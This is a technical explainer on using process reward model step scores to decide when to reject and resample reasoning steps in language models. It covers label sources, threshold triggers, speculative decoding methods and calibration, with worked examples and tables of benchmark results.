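# Using step-by-step verifier scores to decide when to backtrack and resample in multi-step reasoning

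## Steps, step scores and the two ways to use them

On problems that take several operations in a row, such as a long calculation or a proof, a large language model can write out its work in steps that another program can check one by one. Verifier-guided backtracking is a group of inference methods (ways of running a trained model) in which one model writes a solution and a second program scores each step. When a score looks bad, the method discards the latest steps, returns to an earlier point and has the model continue from there. The simpler alternative is to have the model write many complete solutions and keep the one with the best score.

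The generator is the language model that writes the solution. A prefix is a partial solution made up of all the steps so far, and the empty prefix is the problem alone. The verifier judges the generator's work and can be a trained model, a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt, or an ordinary program. A step score is the number it assigns to one step, given the prefix before it. A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to give step scores, while an outcome reward model scores only finished solutions.

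For example, a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of 26 pupils. How many pencils are left? A generator might write the five steps below. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Step | Text | Right? | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The boxes hold 14 × 12 pencils. | yes | 0.98 |
| 2 | 14 × 12 = 168. | yes | 0.97 |
| 3 | The pupils receive 26 × 5 = 120 pencils. | no, 130 | 0.10 |
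| 4 | 168 − 120 = 48. | sound subtraction, wrong number | 0.40 |
| 5 | 48 pencils are left. | no, 38 | 0.30 |

After step 3, a backtracking method would drop that step, keep steps 1 and 2, and sample a new third step. Scores after the first mistake are hard to interpret. In step 4, for example, the subtraction is correct but the resulting number is still useless. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI paper that made PRMs widely known, by training their verifier only on steps up to and including the first incorrect one.

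The definition of a step is a design choice. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning systems, describes a step as a coherent, self-contained unit of thought, which can be anything from a single token to a whole segment of text. Finer steps allow a more detailed search but require more computation. In mathematics, a step is usually a line or paragraph. Program code has no such natural unit, and treating each line as a step can produce hundreds of steps, so *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) prompts the generator to divide its program into functions and scores each function as a step. For an agent, a model that acts on a computer or another environment, a step is one action.

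### Why late checking is costly

If each step of a solution is right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, a 20-step solution is free of error with probability 0.97^20, or about 54%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula for N steps with an error rate of ε per step. All the steps are right with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN), so the chance of success falls exponentially with length even when ε is small.

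If a 20-step solution is checked only at the end and every failure means a fresh start, the generator needs 1/0.54, or about 1.84, attempts on average, which is some 37 steps of writing. In a failed attempt, the first error falls on average between the ninth and tenth steps, so a restart discards eight or nine good steps along with the useless ones written after the error. A perfect verifier that stops each attempt at the first error, but still restarts from the beginning, lowers the average to about 28 steps. Keeping the good prefix and resampling only the wrong step lowers it to 20/0.97, or roughly 21. For a 100-step solution, the average is about 2,100 steps with a check only at the end and full restarts, and 103 with resampling of only the wrong steps.

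These figures are the most that backtracking could save, because they assume that the verifier never errs and that the generator is as likely to get a step right on its second try as on its first. A generator that has misread a question will often misread it again. The calculation also assumes that every mistake leads to a wrong final answer, which isn't always true.

### Two things a step score can mean

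A step score of 0.9 can mean either that the step is probably correct or that a solution continued from it will probably succeed. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) define both kinds of score in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*. The backward-looking score is p(step is correct | question), and the product of these probabilities over a prefix gives the chance that the whole prefix is correct. The forward-looking score, also called the value of the prefix, is the probability that the generator reaches the right answer when it samples onward from the prefix. Besta and colleagues call a model that scores individual steps a "reward model" and one that scores the path starting at a given point a "value model", but much of the literature uses "PRM" for either.

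A prefix's correctness score and its value can be very different. Lightman and colleagues give an example in which their generator correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° in 0.1% of its attempts. One successful solution begins by noting that 100° is not a special angle and that the solver will need trigonometric identities. This is true, so its correctness score should be close to 1, but its value is close to 0. The 0.1% pass rate is the average value of all possible opening steps, weighted by how often the generator writes each one, so a common opening cannot have a value much above 0.1%.

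A prefix can also have low correctness but high value. Suppose the generator in the pencil problem habitually redoes its multiplications before it gives an answer. The prefix that ends with 26 × 5 = 120 contains a false step, so its correctness is 0, but seven in ten continuations might still reach 38, which would make its value 0.7. Something similar happens in practice. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team had people check solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model that ended in the right answer. A substantial share contained faulty steps, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems.

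Value is in principle the right score for deciding whether to backtrack, because the decision compares the chances of success from continuing and from going back. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) makes this explicit for agents. It defines the value of a history as the probability that the agent succeeds when it resumes from there with its remaining budget of steps, and compares this with a restart value, the probability that a fresh run succeeds within a given budget. The drop in value from one step to the next measures how much that step reduced the agent's chance of success. The step that made the run fail can come well before the first visible symptom, such as a failing test.

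Value depends on the generator and the budget. On a hard problem it is low from the first line onward, even if every step is correct, whereas a correctness score drops at the mistake. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, define value differently, as 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer by valid steps and 0 otherwise. A prefix with an invalid step then always scores 0 and a sound prefix of a solvable problem always scores 1, so for solvable problems this value is the same as correctness.

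Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on PRMBench, a benchmark for finding faulty steps. The correctness model was better at detecting errors early in a solution, and the value model was better late in one. They then trained one model to produce both scores and combined them as f = g + β·h, where g is correctness so far, h is estimated future success and β is a weight. The formula comes from A*, a path-finding algorithm that adds the length of the path so far to the estimated length remaining.

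### Where the scores come from

The source of a PRM's step labels largely determines which of the two meanings its scores have. Lightman and colleagues used human labellers, who saw a problem, its final answer and a solution by a fine-tuned GPT-4, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral (valid but making no progress). In the main phase, a labeller stopped at the first negative step. The researchers preferred to show labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because solutions with obvious mistakes would have taught the verifier little. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The PRM then learned to predict each step's label after the step's last token, and its probability for "positive" served as the step score.

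Labels on that scale are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labelling with Monte Carlo sampling. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a model called the completer continues the solution K times from that step (K was 8 in the experiments), and a program compares each final answer with the known one. If m of the K completions are right, the soft label is m/K. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion is right and 0 if none is. Training then usually minimises the cross-entropy −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], where y is the label and r is the verifier's score (*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, 2026). The loss is smallest when r equals y, so training moves the scores toward the labels even when the labels are wrong.

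With soft labels, this procedure trains a value model. Hard labels fall somewhere in between, since a single lucky completion is enough to pass a step. Both kinds of label are noisy at K = 8. A prefix with a 10% chance of success yields no correct completion 43% of the time (0.9^8), and the hard label then marks a possibly flawless step as wrong. A soft label for a prefix with a 50% chance of success has a standard error of about 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) objects that the usual training treats this rough ratio as the true probability, and proposes treating the data as a count of successes in N trials.

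More samples would remove that kind of noise but not the completer's bias. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a PRM with Monte Carlo labels estimates only the completer's chance of reaching the answer from a given step. On a hard problem, the completer may fail even after a good step, as in the trigonometry case. To address this, *GenPRM* (2025) varies K with an estimate of the problem's difficulty.

Another difficulty is the number of completions, which is 128 for a 16-step solution at K = 8. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search for the first error. The method samples completions from the middle of the solution. If any succeeds, it assumes the first half is sound and searches the second half. If none does, the error is very probably in the first half. For 16 steps, the search takes four rounds, or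 32 completions.

The Qwen team compared the sources of labels directly, using 7-billion-parameter PRMs and two tests. The first measured accuracy when the PRM picked the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks. In the second, ProcessBench, the PRM must find the first faulty step in a solution or judge that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score balances success on faulty and error-free solutions.

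| Source of step labels | Labelled samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 8 completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking reverses between the two tests. The best-of-8 differences are small, but the gap on ProcessBench is large, and human labels did best there with less than a third of the data. Monte Carlo labels seem to teach a model to recognise solutions that will reach a correct answer, while human labels seem to teach it to find the step that went wrong. Finding that step matters more to a method that cuts a solution at a particular step than the best-of-8 figures alone suggest. The same team also found that step labels worked best when the Monte Carlo estimate and the judge agreed. They discarded every sample on which the two placed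 the error differently, and a model trained on the remaining 40% or so did as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's full dataset.

Most step labels still come from people or from sampled continuations, according to *LeanPRM* (2026). Its own labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

### Combining step scores into one number

To rank whole solutions, a method must reduce each solution's step scores to one number. The common choices are the last score, the lowest, the product and the mean. For the pencil solution, these are 0.30, 0.10, 0.011 and 0.55. The mean is the most forgiving because good steps offset a bad one, and *FunPRM* uses it for code. Wang and colleagues used the lowest score, reasoning that a solution is only as good as its worst step.

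The product is the natural choice if the scores are probabilities that each step is correct, and Lightman and colleagues used it. It penalizes longer solutions. A 25-step solution in which every step scores 0.97 gets 0.47, while a five-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.60 and the rest at 0.97 gets 0.53. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the product and the minimum step score performed almost equally well, with 78.2% and 77.6% correct answers respectively at 1,860 samples per problem.

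Multiplying value scores makes little sense, because each score already estimates how the whole solution will end, so the product counts the same evidence repeatedly. For this reason, the Qwen team argued for using the last score with PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. In their experiments, the last score did clearly better for those PRMs, while the product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on human or model judgements. Cinquin and colleagues found a less clear advantage when they tested a PRM whose training data had passed the Qwen team's agreement filter. Across 23 sets of mathematical problems, the last score reached 72.7% and the minimum, mean and product reached between 72.0% and 72.2%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The sum (67.6%) and the maximum (68.8%) were significantly worse, as expected, since a sum rewards padding and a maximum ignores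 mistakes.

### Choosing afterwards or intervening midway

At inference time, a method can use step scores to choose among several completed solutions, or it can act on the scores while a solution is still being generated. Outcome-only reranking is the simplest form of the first approach and scores only the finished solution.

The two uses place different demands on the verifier. When choosing among finished solutions, one pass of a PRM over each gives all its step scores, and an error matters only if it changes which solution ranks first. Intervening requires a verdict on each step before the later steps exist. A false alarm rejects a correct step, and a verifier that does this to 5% of correct steps will interrupt 64% of flawless 20-step solutions at least once. A missed error lets a wrong step through. Lightman and colleagues give an example from a probability problem about two bags of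 coloured balls, where the generator counted five favourable outcomes instead of ten and the PRM gave the step a high score. Intermediate scores are also weaker evidence than final ones. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between score and eventual correctness is weaker the further the score is from the end of the solution.

Several standard search methods use these scores, and most of them go back without having a separate rule for it.

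**Best-of-N** samples N complete solutions from the problem alone and selects the one with the highest combined score. Each new sample in effect backtracks to the empty prefix, whatever the scores were, and never to a point inside a solution.

**Beam search** extends several prefixes of equal length in parallel. In one setup, Cinquin and colleagues hold four prefixes, sample six next steps from each, score all the extensions and keep the best four. The search backtracks when all extensions of one prefix are dropped and extensions of another replace them. This can abandon many steps at once, but the search cannot return to a prefix it has dropped.

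**Greedy best-first search** keeps a list of every prefix it has not yet extended. It takes the highest-scoring one, samples several next steps from it, adds the resulting prefixes to the list, and repeats until it reaches a complete solution. It backtracks whenever the highest-scoring prefix is an older, shorter one, and it can go back any number of steps.

**Monte Carlo tree search** builds a tree of prefixes over many rounds. Each round starts at the root and follows branches, favouring those with good scores but leaving some chance for those with few visits. It then adds a new step, has the generator finish the solution, and uses the result's score to update the average of every prefix on the path. The search backtracks between rounds, when a branch's average has fallen enough that the next round leaves that path at an earlier step.

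Explicit backtracking, by contrast, can work with a single current prefix. After each step, the method applies a trigger, the rule that turns step scores into a decision to reject. If the trigger fires, the method discards the latest steps and resamples, drawing a new continuation from the prefix it kept. Besta and colleagues list "backtrack" separately from "prune", which only deletes branches from a tree. With only one prefix, there is no other candidate to fall back on when the trigger rejects a good step, and the method recovers that step only if the generator happens to write it again.

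## Deciding when a score is low enough to reject a step

The simplest trigger compares each step score with a fixed number, the threshold. The whole method then fits in a short loop:

1. Start from the empty prefix.
2. The generator proposes the next step.
3. The verifier scores that step, given the prefix.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, add the step to the prefix.
5. Otherwise discard the step, return to the same prefix and generate a replacement.
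6. Repeat from line 2 until the solution is complete.

Line 5 discards a single step; choosing an earlier step to return to is a separate decision. The line also doesn't specify which model writes the replacement or whether the verifier checks it. In the four methods below, a small generator proposes the steps and a large one rewrites those that fail, so at most one step is rejected at each position in the solution. The methods are designed to reach large-model accuracy with less computation. They differ mainly in what triggers a rejection, which makes the triggers easy to compare. But part of any gain over the small model comes from the large model's greater ability, so we can learn little from these methods about resampling from the same generator.

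### A fixed threshold

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, run this loop with a PRM and a threshold of 0.7. Ordinary speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small model draft a few tokens ahead. The large model checks them in parallel and keeps those that fit its own probabilities. The output then follows the large model's distribution, but a sound step can be rejected because the large model would have worded it differently. Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding judges the whole step by its PRM score instead of its wording.

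The expected score is highest when the loop keeps every small-model step whose score is at least the average score of the steps the large model would write from the same prefix. If a budget limits how many steps the large model may write, this threshold may have to drop so that the large model replaces only the worst drafts. Liao and colleagues prove that under such a budget a hard cutoff does at least as well as any rule that accepts a step with a probability that grows gradually with its score. In their tests with similar compute, the cutoff also gave the highest accuracy, and accepting steps at random gave the lowest.

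R changes from one prefix to the next, so the best cutoff does too, but the default method uses 0.7 everywhere. The table gives its accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The average covers six benchmarks: MATH500 (500 competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems), a set of Chinese college-entrance problems, OlympiadBench, and two sets of science questions, GPQA Diamond and MMLU STEM.

| Small and large model (parameters) | Average, large model alone | Average, with threshold 0.7 | MATH500, large model alone | MATH500, with threshold 0.7 |
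|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 65.3% | 66.1% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | 71.8% | 72.7% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | 59.9% | 59.4% | 77.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 41.4% | 41.9% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

Accuracy improves only slightly, but the amount of computation falls substantially. On MATH500, the 7B and 72B pair needed about 4.4 times fewer floating-point operations than the 72B model alone, including the PRM's computation. With the 1.5B and 7B pair, the large model generated nothing on 48% of the MATH500 problems. That share was 84% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 19% on the hardest, so the threshold directed most of the large model's computation to the hard problems.

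The method also depends on a verifier that suits the task. For open-ended requests, Liao and colleagues had no PRM, so they used an outcome reward model. Its scores have no upper or lower limit, and the team set the threshold at 0. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the small and large models together won 18.9% of comparisons, while the small model alone won 7.1% and the large one alone won 24.5%.

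Liao and colleagues also varied the threshold. Averages over the six benchmarks were as follows.

| Small model, large model, PRM | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 7B, 7B | 65.5% | 66.1% | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.3% |
| 7B, 72B, 7B | 71.6% | 72.7% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| 1.5B, 72B, 1.5B | 68.6% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 71.8% | 71.8% |

In the top two rows, accuracy peaks at a threshold of 0.7 and then moves toward the large model's accuracy, because a strict threshold also rejects small-model steps that were better than their replacements. In the bottom row, the small model and the PRM are both much weaker than the large model, and accuracy keeps rising up to 0.9. A threshold that works for one pair of models can therefore be too lenient for another. Accuracy varies by only about a point within each of the top two rows, and a point on MATH500 is five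 problems. Liao and colleagues also report slightly higher figures with a threshold tuned for each benchmark, but those are the best results from the same sweep on the same test questions, so they overstate the method's accuracy.

### False alarms and missed errors

Raising the threshold catches more wrong steps but also rejects more correct ones. The severity of this tradeoff depends on how well the verifier's scores separate the two. As an invented example, suppose a generator gets 3% of its steps wrong, and its verifier scores a correct step below t with probability t⁸ and a wrong step below t with probability t. Most correct steps then score close to 1, while the scores of wrong steps are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

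| Threshold | False alarms, per correct step | Missed errors, per wrong step | Flawless 20-step solutions with at least one false alarm | Rejected steps that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 50% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 40% | 29% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 5.8% | 30% | 70% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 20% | 97% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 10% | nearly 100% | 94% |

Raising the rejection threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 catches one more of every ten wrong steps but more than triples the false alarms. Wrong steps are rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate means that most rejected steps are correct.

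The longer a solution is, the more likely the verifier is to reject at least one correct step. If it rejects each correct step independently with probability α, the chance of at least one false rejection in n correct steps is 1 − (1 − α)^n. With α = 5% and n = 20, that is about 64%.

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
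| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% | nearly 100% |

To keep the chance at 10% over 20 steps, the verifier would have to reject no more than one correct step in 190.

The extra generation caused by a false alarm depends on how much the generator must redo. If it redraws only the rejected step, a 5% false-alarm rate per step raises the average number of steps generated for a flawless 20-step solution from 20 to about 21. If it starts over after each false alarm, it needs 2.8 flawless attempts on average to get one past the verifier. Redrawing also carries a small risk to accuracy, since the replacement for a correct step may be wrong. If 3% of generated steps are wrong and the verifier misses 30% of those, about one false alarm in a hundred replaces a correct step with a wrong one.

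These calculations assume that false alarms are independent. In practice, a verifier that gives a correct step a low score will often do the same when the step is reworded. A loop that resamples until a step passes can then get stuck, or accept a worse step that happens to score well.

Results on MATH500, where solutions average 18 steps, give some idea of how often a threshold interrupts good solutions. At a threshold of 0.7, the 7B model rewrote at least one step in 52% of the problems. The 1.5B model alone answers 73.8% of the problems correctly, so it fails on only about 26%. It would therefore have solved at least about half of the problems in which the 7B model intervened without any help. Some of those interventions may have repaired a real error that the 1.5B model would later have corrected, but many must have been needless.

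No threshold can catch every error, because a verifier sometimes scores a wrong step about as highly as correct ones. *From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) gives an example in which a solution to a word problem adds 175 diamonds, 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gets 535 instead of 595. The PRM gave the wrong sum a score of 0.9615 and each of the correct steps before it 0.9621. Any threshold low enough to accept ordinary correct steps would also accept the wrong sum.

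### A threshold that follows the large model

The calculation with r and R puts the ideal cutoff at the large model's average score from the current prefix, a number that the loop cannot know without running the large model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Reasoning via Speculative Search*, estimate it from the large model's earlier steps. Their method works inside a tree search such as beam search. At each level the small model drafts all the candidate steps, the PRM scores them, and the large model rewrites every candidate that falls below the threshold. The scores of the rewritten steps then update the threshold for the next level:

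new threshold = θ × old threshold + (1 − θ) × estimated quality of the large model's steps

The next threshold is a weighted average of the current threshold, which has weight θ = 0.9, and an estimate from the scores of the large model's latest steps. The estimate can be the mean of those scores, an upper confidence bound on that mean, or their maximum. For example, if the current threshold is 0.80 and the latest scores average 0.70, using the mean gives a next threshold of 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.79. When the large model has written few steps, the method also counts the small-model steps that passed.

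The update is deliberately slow. In these experiments the large model's scores tended to fall as a solution grew longer, so an average over earlier levels is usually higher than the current one. If the threshold is at least as high as the large model's average, every accepted step scores at least that average and every rewritten step scores that average in expectation, so the mixture's expected score is no worse than the large model's alone. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that this holds throughout a search, assuming that scores follow normal distributions and that the large model's average falls at each level. The guarantee covers only PRM scores, not whether the steps are correct. In their case study of the accuracy lost on GSM8K, the main cause was misleading steps that the PRM scored too highly.

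The main tests of Speculative Search paired compressed 72B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, or 70B and 8B Llama 3 models, in a beam search with six candidates per level. With Qwen on 100 MATH problems, it reached 87% accuracy in 82 seconds per problem, compared with 87% in 276 seconds for the large model alone and 88% in 142 seconds for ordinary speculative decoding. On 100 GSM8K problems, it reached 96% in 48 seconds, compared with 97% in 138 seconds for the large model alone. With another PRM, Math-Shepherd, it was 2.12 times as fast as speculative decoding on GSM8K, with 94% accuracy compared with 95%.

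On 50 MATH problems, Wang and colleagues also compared the moving threshold with simpler triggers in the same system.

| Trigger in Speculative Search | Accuracy | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Moving threshold | 88% | 71 |
| Fixed threshold | 80% | 69 |
| Reject half of the steps at random | 80% | 100 |
| Reject a fixed share of the lowest-scoring steps | 84% | 105 |

A fixed threshold did no better than chance here, though it was faster. This is only weak evidence against Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding, because the eight-point gap amounts to four problems and the best threshold varies by PRM and model.

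### Comparing a step with its likely replacement

A low score suggests that the current step is poor, but it doesn't indicate whether a replacement will be better. *ARBITRAGE* (Maheswaran, Tiwari et al., 2025) measured how much work this wastes in Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding. When the threshold sent 70% of steps to the large model, about 40% of all steps came back with a PRM score no higher than the small model's, so about four in seven rewrites were wasted by that measure.

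Rewriting a step with the large model is wasted effort in two cases. Sometimes the PRM gives a low score to a step that is essentially correct, and the large model rewrites it needlessly. On the hardest problems, both models can have the same gap in reasoning, so the large model repeats the small model's mistake. Maheswaran and colleagues give an example of the first case, a MATH500 problem whose answer is 270/7 and whose solution needs the interior angles of a regular heptagon. A fixed threshold rejected two correct steps in the small model's solution, and the large model replaced them with steps that were almost identical in content and led to the same answer.

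Arbitrage therefore uses the advantage, Δ = s_large − s_small, where each s is the PRM score of the step that the corresponding model writes from the same prefix. An ideal trigger would reject the small model's step whenever Δ exceeds a chosen margin. Suppose the small model's step scores 0.55 and the large model's would score 0.57. A fixed threshold of 0.7 triggers a rewrite that gains only 0.02. If the scores are 0.75 and 0.95, the same threshold keeps the small model's step and misses a gain of 0.20. With a margin between 0.02 and 0.20, the ideal trigger would keep the small model's step in the first case and reject it in the second. However, computing Δ requires generating the large model's step, which is the computation the method should avoid.

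Maheswaran and colleagues trained a router, a 1.5B model that reads the prefix and the small model's step and estimates the probability that the large model would write a better one. They took 30,000 questions from a public mathematics dataset, had both models write a step from each prefix, and labelled each pair by whether the large model's step was better (Δ > 0). With Llama models, this was true for only 38% of steps. They then balanced the two classes, because a router trained on the raw data mostly recommended keeping the small model's step.

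In use, the router replaces the PRM, and the loop rejects a step when the estimated probability exceeds a threshold. Tests on MATH500 and OlympiadBench paired a 1B-parameter Llama 3 model with an 8B one, an 8B model with a 70B one, or a full-precision model with a compressed copy of itself. Arbitrage was more accurate than Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding at nearly every acceptance rate. At equal accuracy, it ran up to 1.62 times as fast on MATH500 and up to 1.97 times as fast on OlympiadBench.

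The router predicts poorly whether a single step should be replaced. In the development tests, it correctly classified about 70% of the steps worth keeping and 73% of those worth replacing, and the rank correlation between its estimates and the real advantage was only about 0.15. It still beats a threshold on the PRM score, which suggests that the absolute score carries little information about whether a second attempt will help. The router's training labels also come from a PRM, so a large-model step that the PRM wrongly scores as better counts as an improvement in training.

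### Checks without a PRM

A PRM adds another model to run at every step, and most PRMs handle only mathematics. SpecGuard, the method of Purohit and colleagues, instead scores steps with two signals from inside the generator. The log-probability check takes the lowest log-probability that the generator gave to any token in the step, on the theory that a mistake often shows up as one unlikely token. The grounding check uses the generator's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It multiplies the attention matrices of the last three layers to estimate how much of each new token's attention goes back to the problem and the accepted steps, then keeps the lowest value in the step.

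SpecGuard scales both values to a common range, adds them with weights of 0.3 for log-probability and 0.7 for grounding, and accepts the step if the total reaches 0.7. The full method also draws 16 versions of each step and checks the one most similar in meaning to the rest. If that version fails, the large model draws 16 versions. The comparison below uses Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5B and 7B parameters, the same pair as in the first row of Liao and colleagues' results.

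| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 83.0% | 94.7% | 40.6% |
| Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding | 82.4% | 94.4% | 39.6% |
| SpecGuard, one version per step | 83.6% | 95.6% | 40.7% |
| SpecGuard, 16 versions per step | 85.4% | 95.8% | 41.2% |

More than half of SpecGuard's MATH500 gain over Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding comes from the extra versions. The single-version row is the fairer comparison, and there SpecGuard leads by 1.2 points, or six problems. Purohit and colleagues also ran Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding with a 1.5B PRM. With a 7B PRM, Liao and colleagues had measured 84.6% on MATH500 and 42.1% on OlympiadBench, both higher than single-version SpecGuard. The case for SpecGuard therefore depends more on its not needing a PRM than on its accuracy.

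The evidence on speed is narrower than the headline claim of about 11% lower latency suggests. On GSM8K, SpecGuard took 34 minutes, against more than 41 for a variant of Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding that also draws 16 versions of each step. That variant is a weak baseline because it reached only 88.7% accuracy, well below the ordinary method's 94.4%.

Log-probability seems to be the weaker of the two signals. Without the grounding check, SpecGuard's MATH500 accuracy fell from 85.4% to 83.2%. In Speculative Search's 50-problem test, replacing the PRM with the large model's log-probabilities cut accuracy from 88% to 78%.

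Purohit and colleagues also derive a bound on false alarms. If a correct step fails the log-probability check with probability at most ε₁ and the grounding check with probability at most ε₂, SpecGuard rejects it with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. If each check fails 2.5% of correct steps, SpecGuard could reject up to 5% of them.

### Calibration

Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding and SpecGuard both use a threshold of 0.7, but the thresholds aren't comparable, because the first applies to a PRM's output and the second to a weighted sum of rescaled log-probabilities and attention weights. Calibration gives a score a fixed meaning. A verifier is calibrated if the success rate of steps matches their score, so that 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 succeed. For a value score, a step succeeds if the generator goes on to reach the right answer.

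Methods that only rank candidates don't need calibrated scores. Squaring every score turns 0.8 into 0.64 but leaves the order unchanged, so best-of-N and beam search make the same choices. A fixed threshold of 0.7, however, now rejects a step it used to accept. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 restores the old behaviour, so tuning can correct a distortion that is the same everywhere. It cannot correct one that varies with the generator or the problem, because no single threshold is then right for every case.

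Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found such a distortion. They tested the Qwen team's 7B PRM on solutions by six generators. For every prefix, they had the generator write eight continuations and used the share of correct ones as the true chance of success. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups prefixes into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its actual success rate, weighted by bin size. For example, if one bin has 60 prefixes with an average score of 0.9 that succeed 70% of the time, and another has 40 with an average score of 0.3 that succeed 25% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

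The table shows the error for three of the generators before and after the correction that Park and colleagues propose, on MATH500 and on 60 problems from AIME, a harder American competition. R1-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
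| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Nearly all of the error before correction was overestimation. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same PRM was off by 0.10 on MATH500 and by 0.35 on AIME, so a threshold tuned on MATH500 would be far too lenient on AIME. Part of this gap arises because a step score can mean either correctness or value. A PRM trained partly on judgements of correctness will rate a sound partial solution to a hard problem highly, which counts as overconfidence when the score is measured against value.

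Standard remedies, such as temperature scaling, apply one fixed curve to every score. Like changing the threshold, they help only if the distortion is the same everywhere, and they worked poorly on AIME in these tests. Park and colleagues instead retrained a small part of the PRM, which can account for the question and the position in the solution. They drew 500 problems from the MATH training set, had the generator write eight solutions to each, and sampled eight continuations from every prefix.

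The new PRM predicts three quantiles of the chance of success (10%, 50% and 90%) instead of a single number. For quantile β, true chance p and prediction r, the training loss is β(p − r) when the prediction is too low and (1 − β)(r − p) when it is too high. At β = 0.1, the loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so training pushes the prediction down to a cautious lower bound that the true chance exceeds about 90% of the time.

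On a variant of the error measure that gives every bin equal weight, the correction made the scores for Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500 slightly worse. The tiny final error for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is easy to achieve, since that model solves 0.4% of the problems and a PRM that always predicts about zero will be almost exactly right.

Park and colleagues mention backtracking on a low predicted chance of success as one use for calibrated scores, but they tested the scores for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each solution is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For this to reach a target C, N must be at least log(1 − C)/log(1 − p). With C = 0.99, a problem with p = 0.8 needs 3 samples, one with p = 0.5 needs 7 and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. An inflated score therefore leads to too few samples. If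 the PRM reports 0.8 when the true probability is 0.1, the method stops after 3 samples and has a 27% chance of holding a correct solution. The formula also assumes that the verifier can identify a correct solution among the samples.

In the experiments, the PRM scored the problem before the generator wrote anything, the formula used the 10% quantile as p, and the maximum number of samples was 64. The original PRM then ranked the finished solutions. These are the results on MATH500.

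| Generator | One sample | Always 64 samples | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, calibrated scores | Average samples, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

The original scores were so high that the formula allocated only about one sample per problem, whichever model was generating, and the benefit of sampling disappeared. Calibrated scores preserved most of that benefit with between a quarter and two thirds of the computation. On AIME they saved little, because the calibrated PRM rated most problems as hard and the formula allocated more than 90% of the full budget. Accuracy there ranged from 7 points above to 9 points below that of the fixed 64 samples, a difference of about five problems in either direction.

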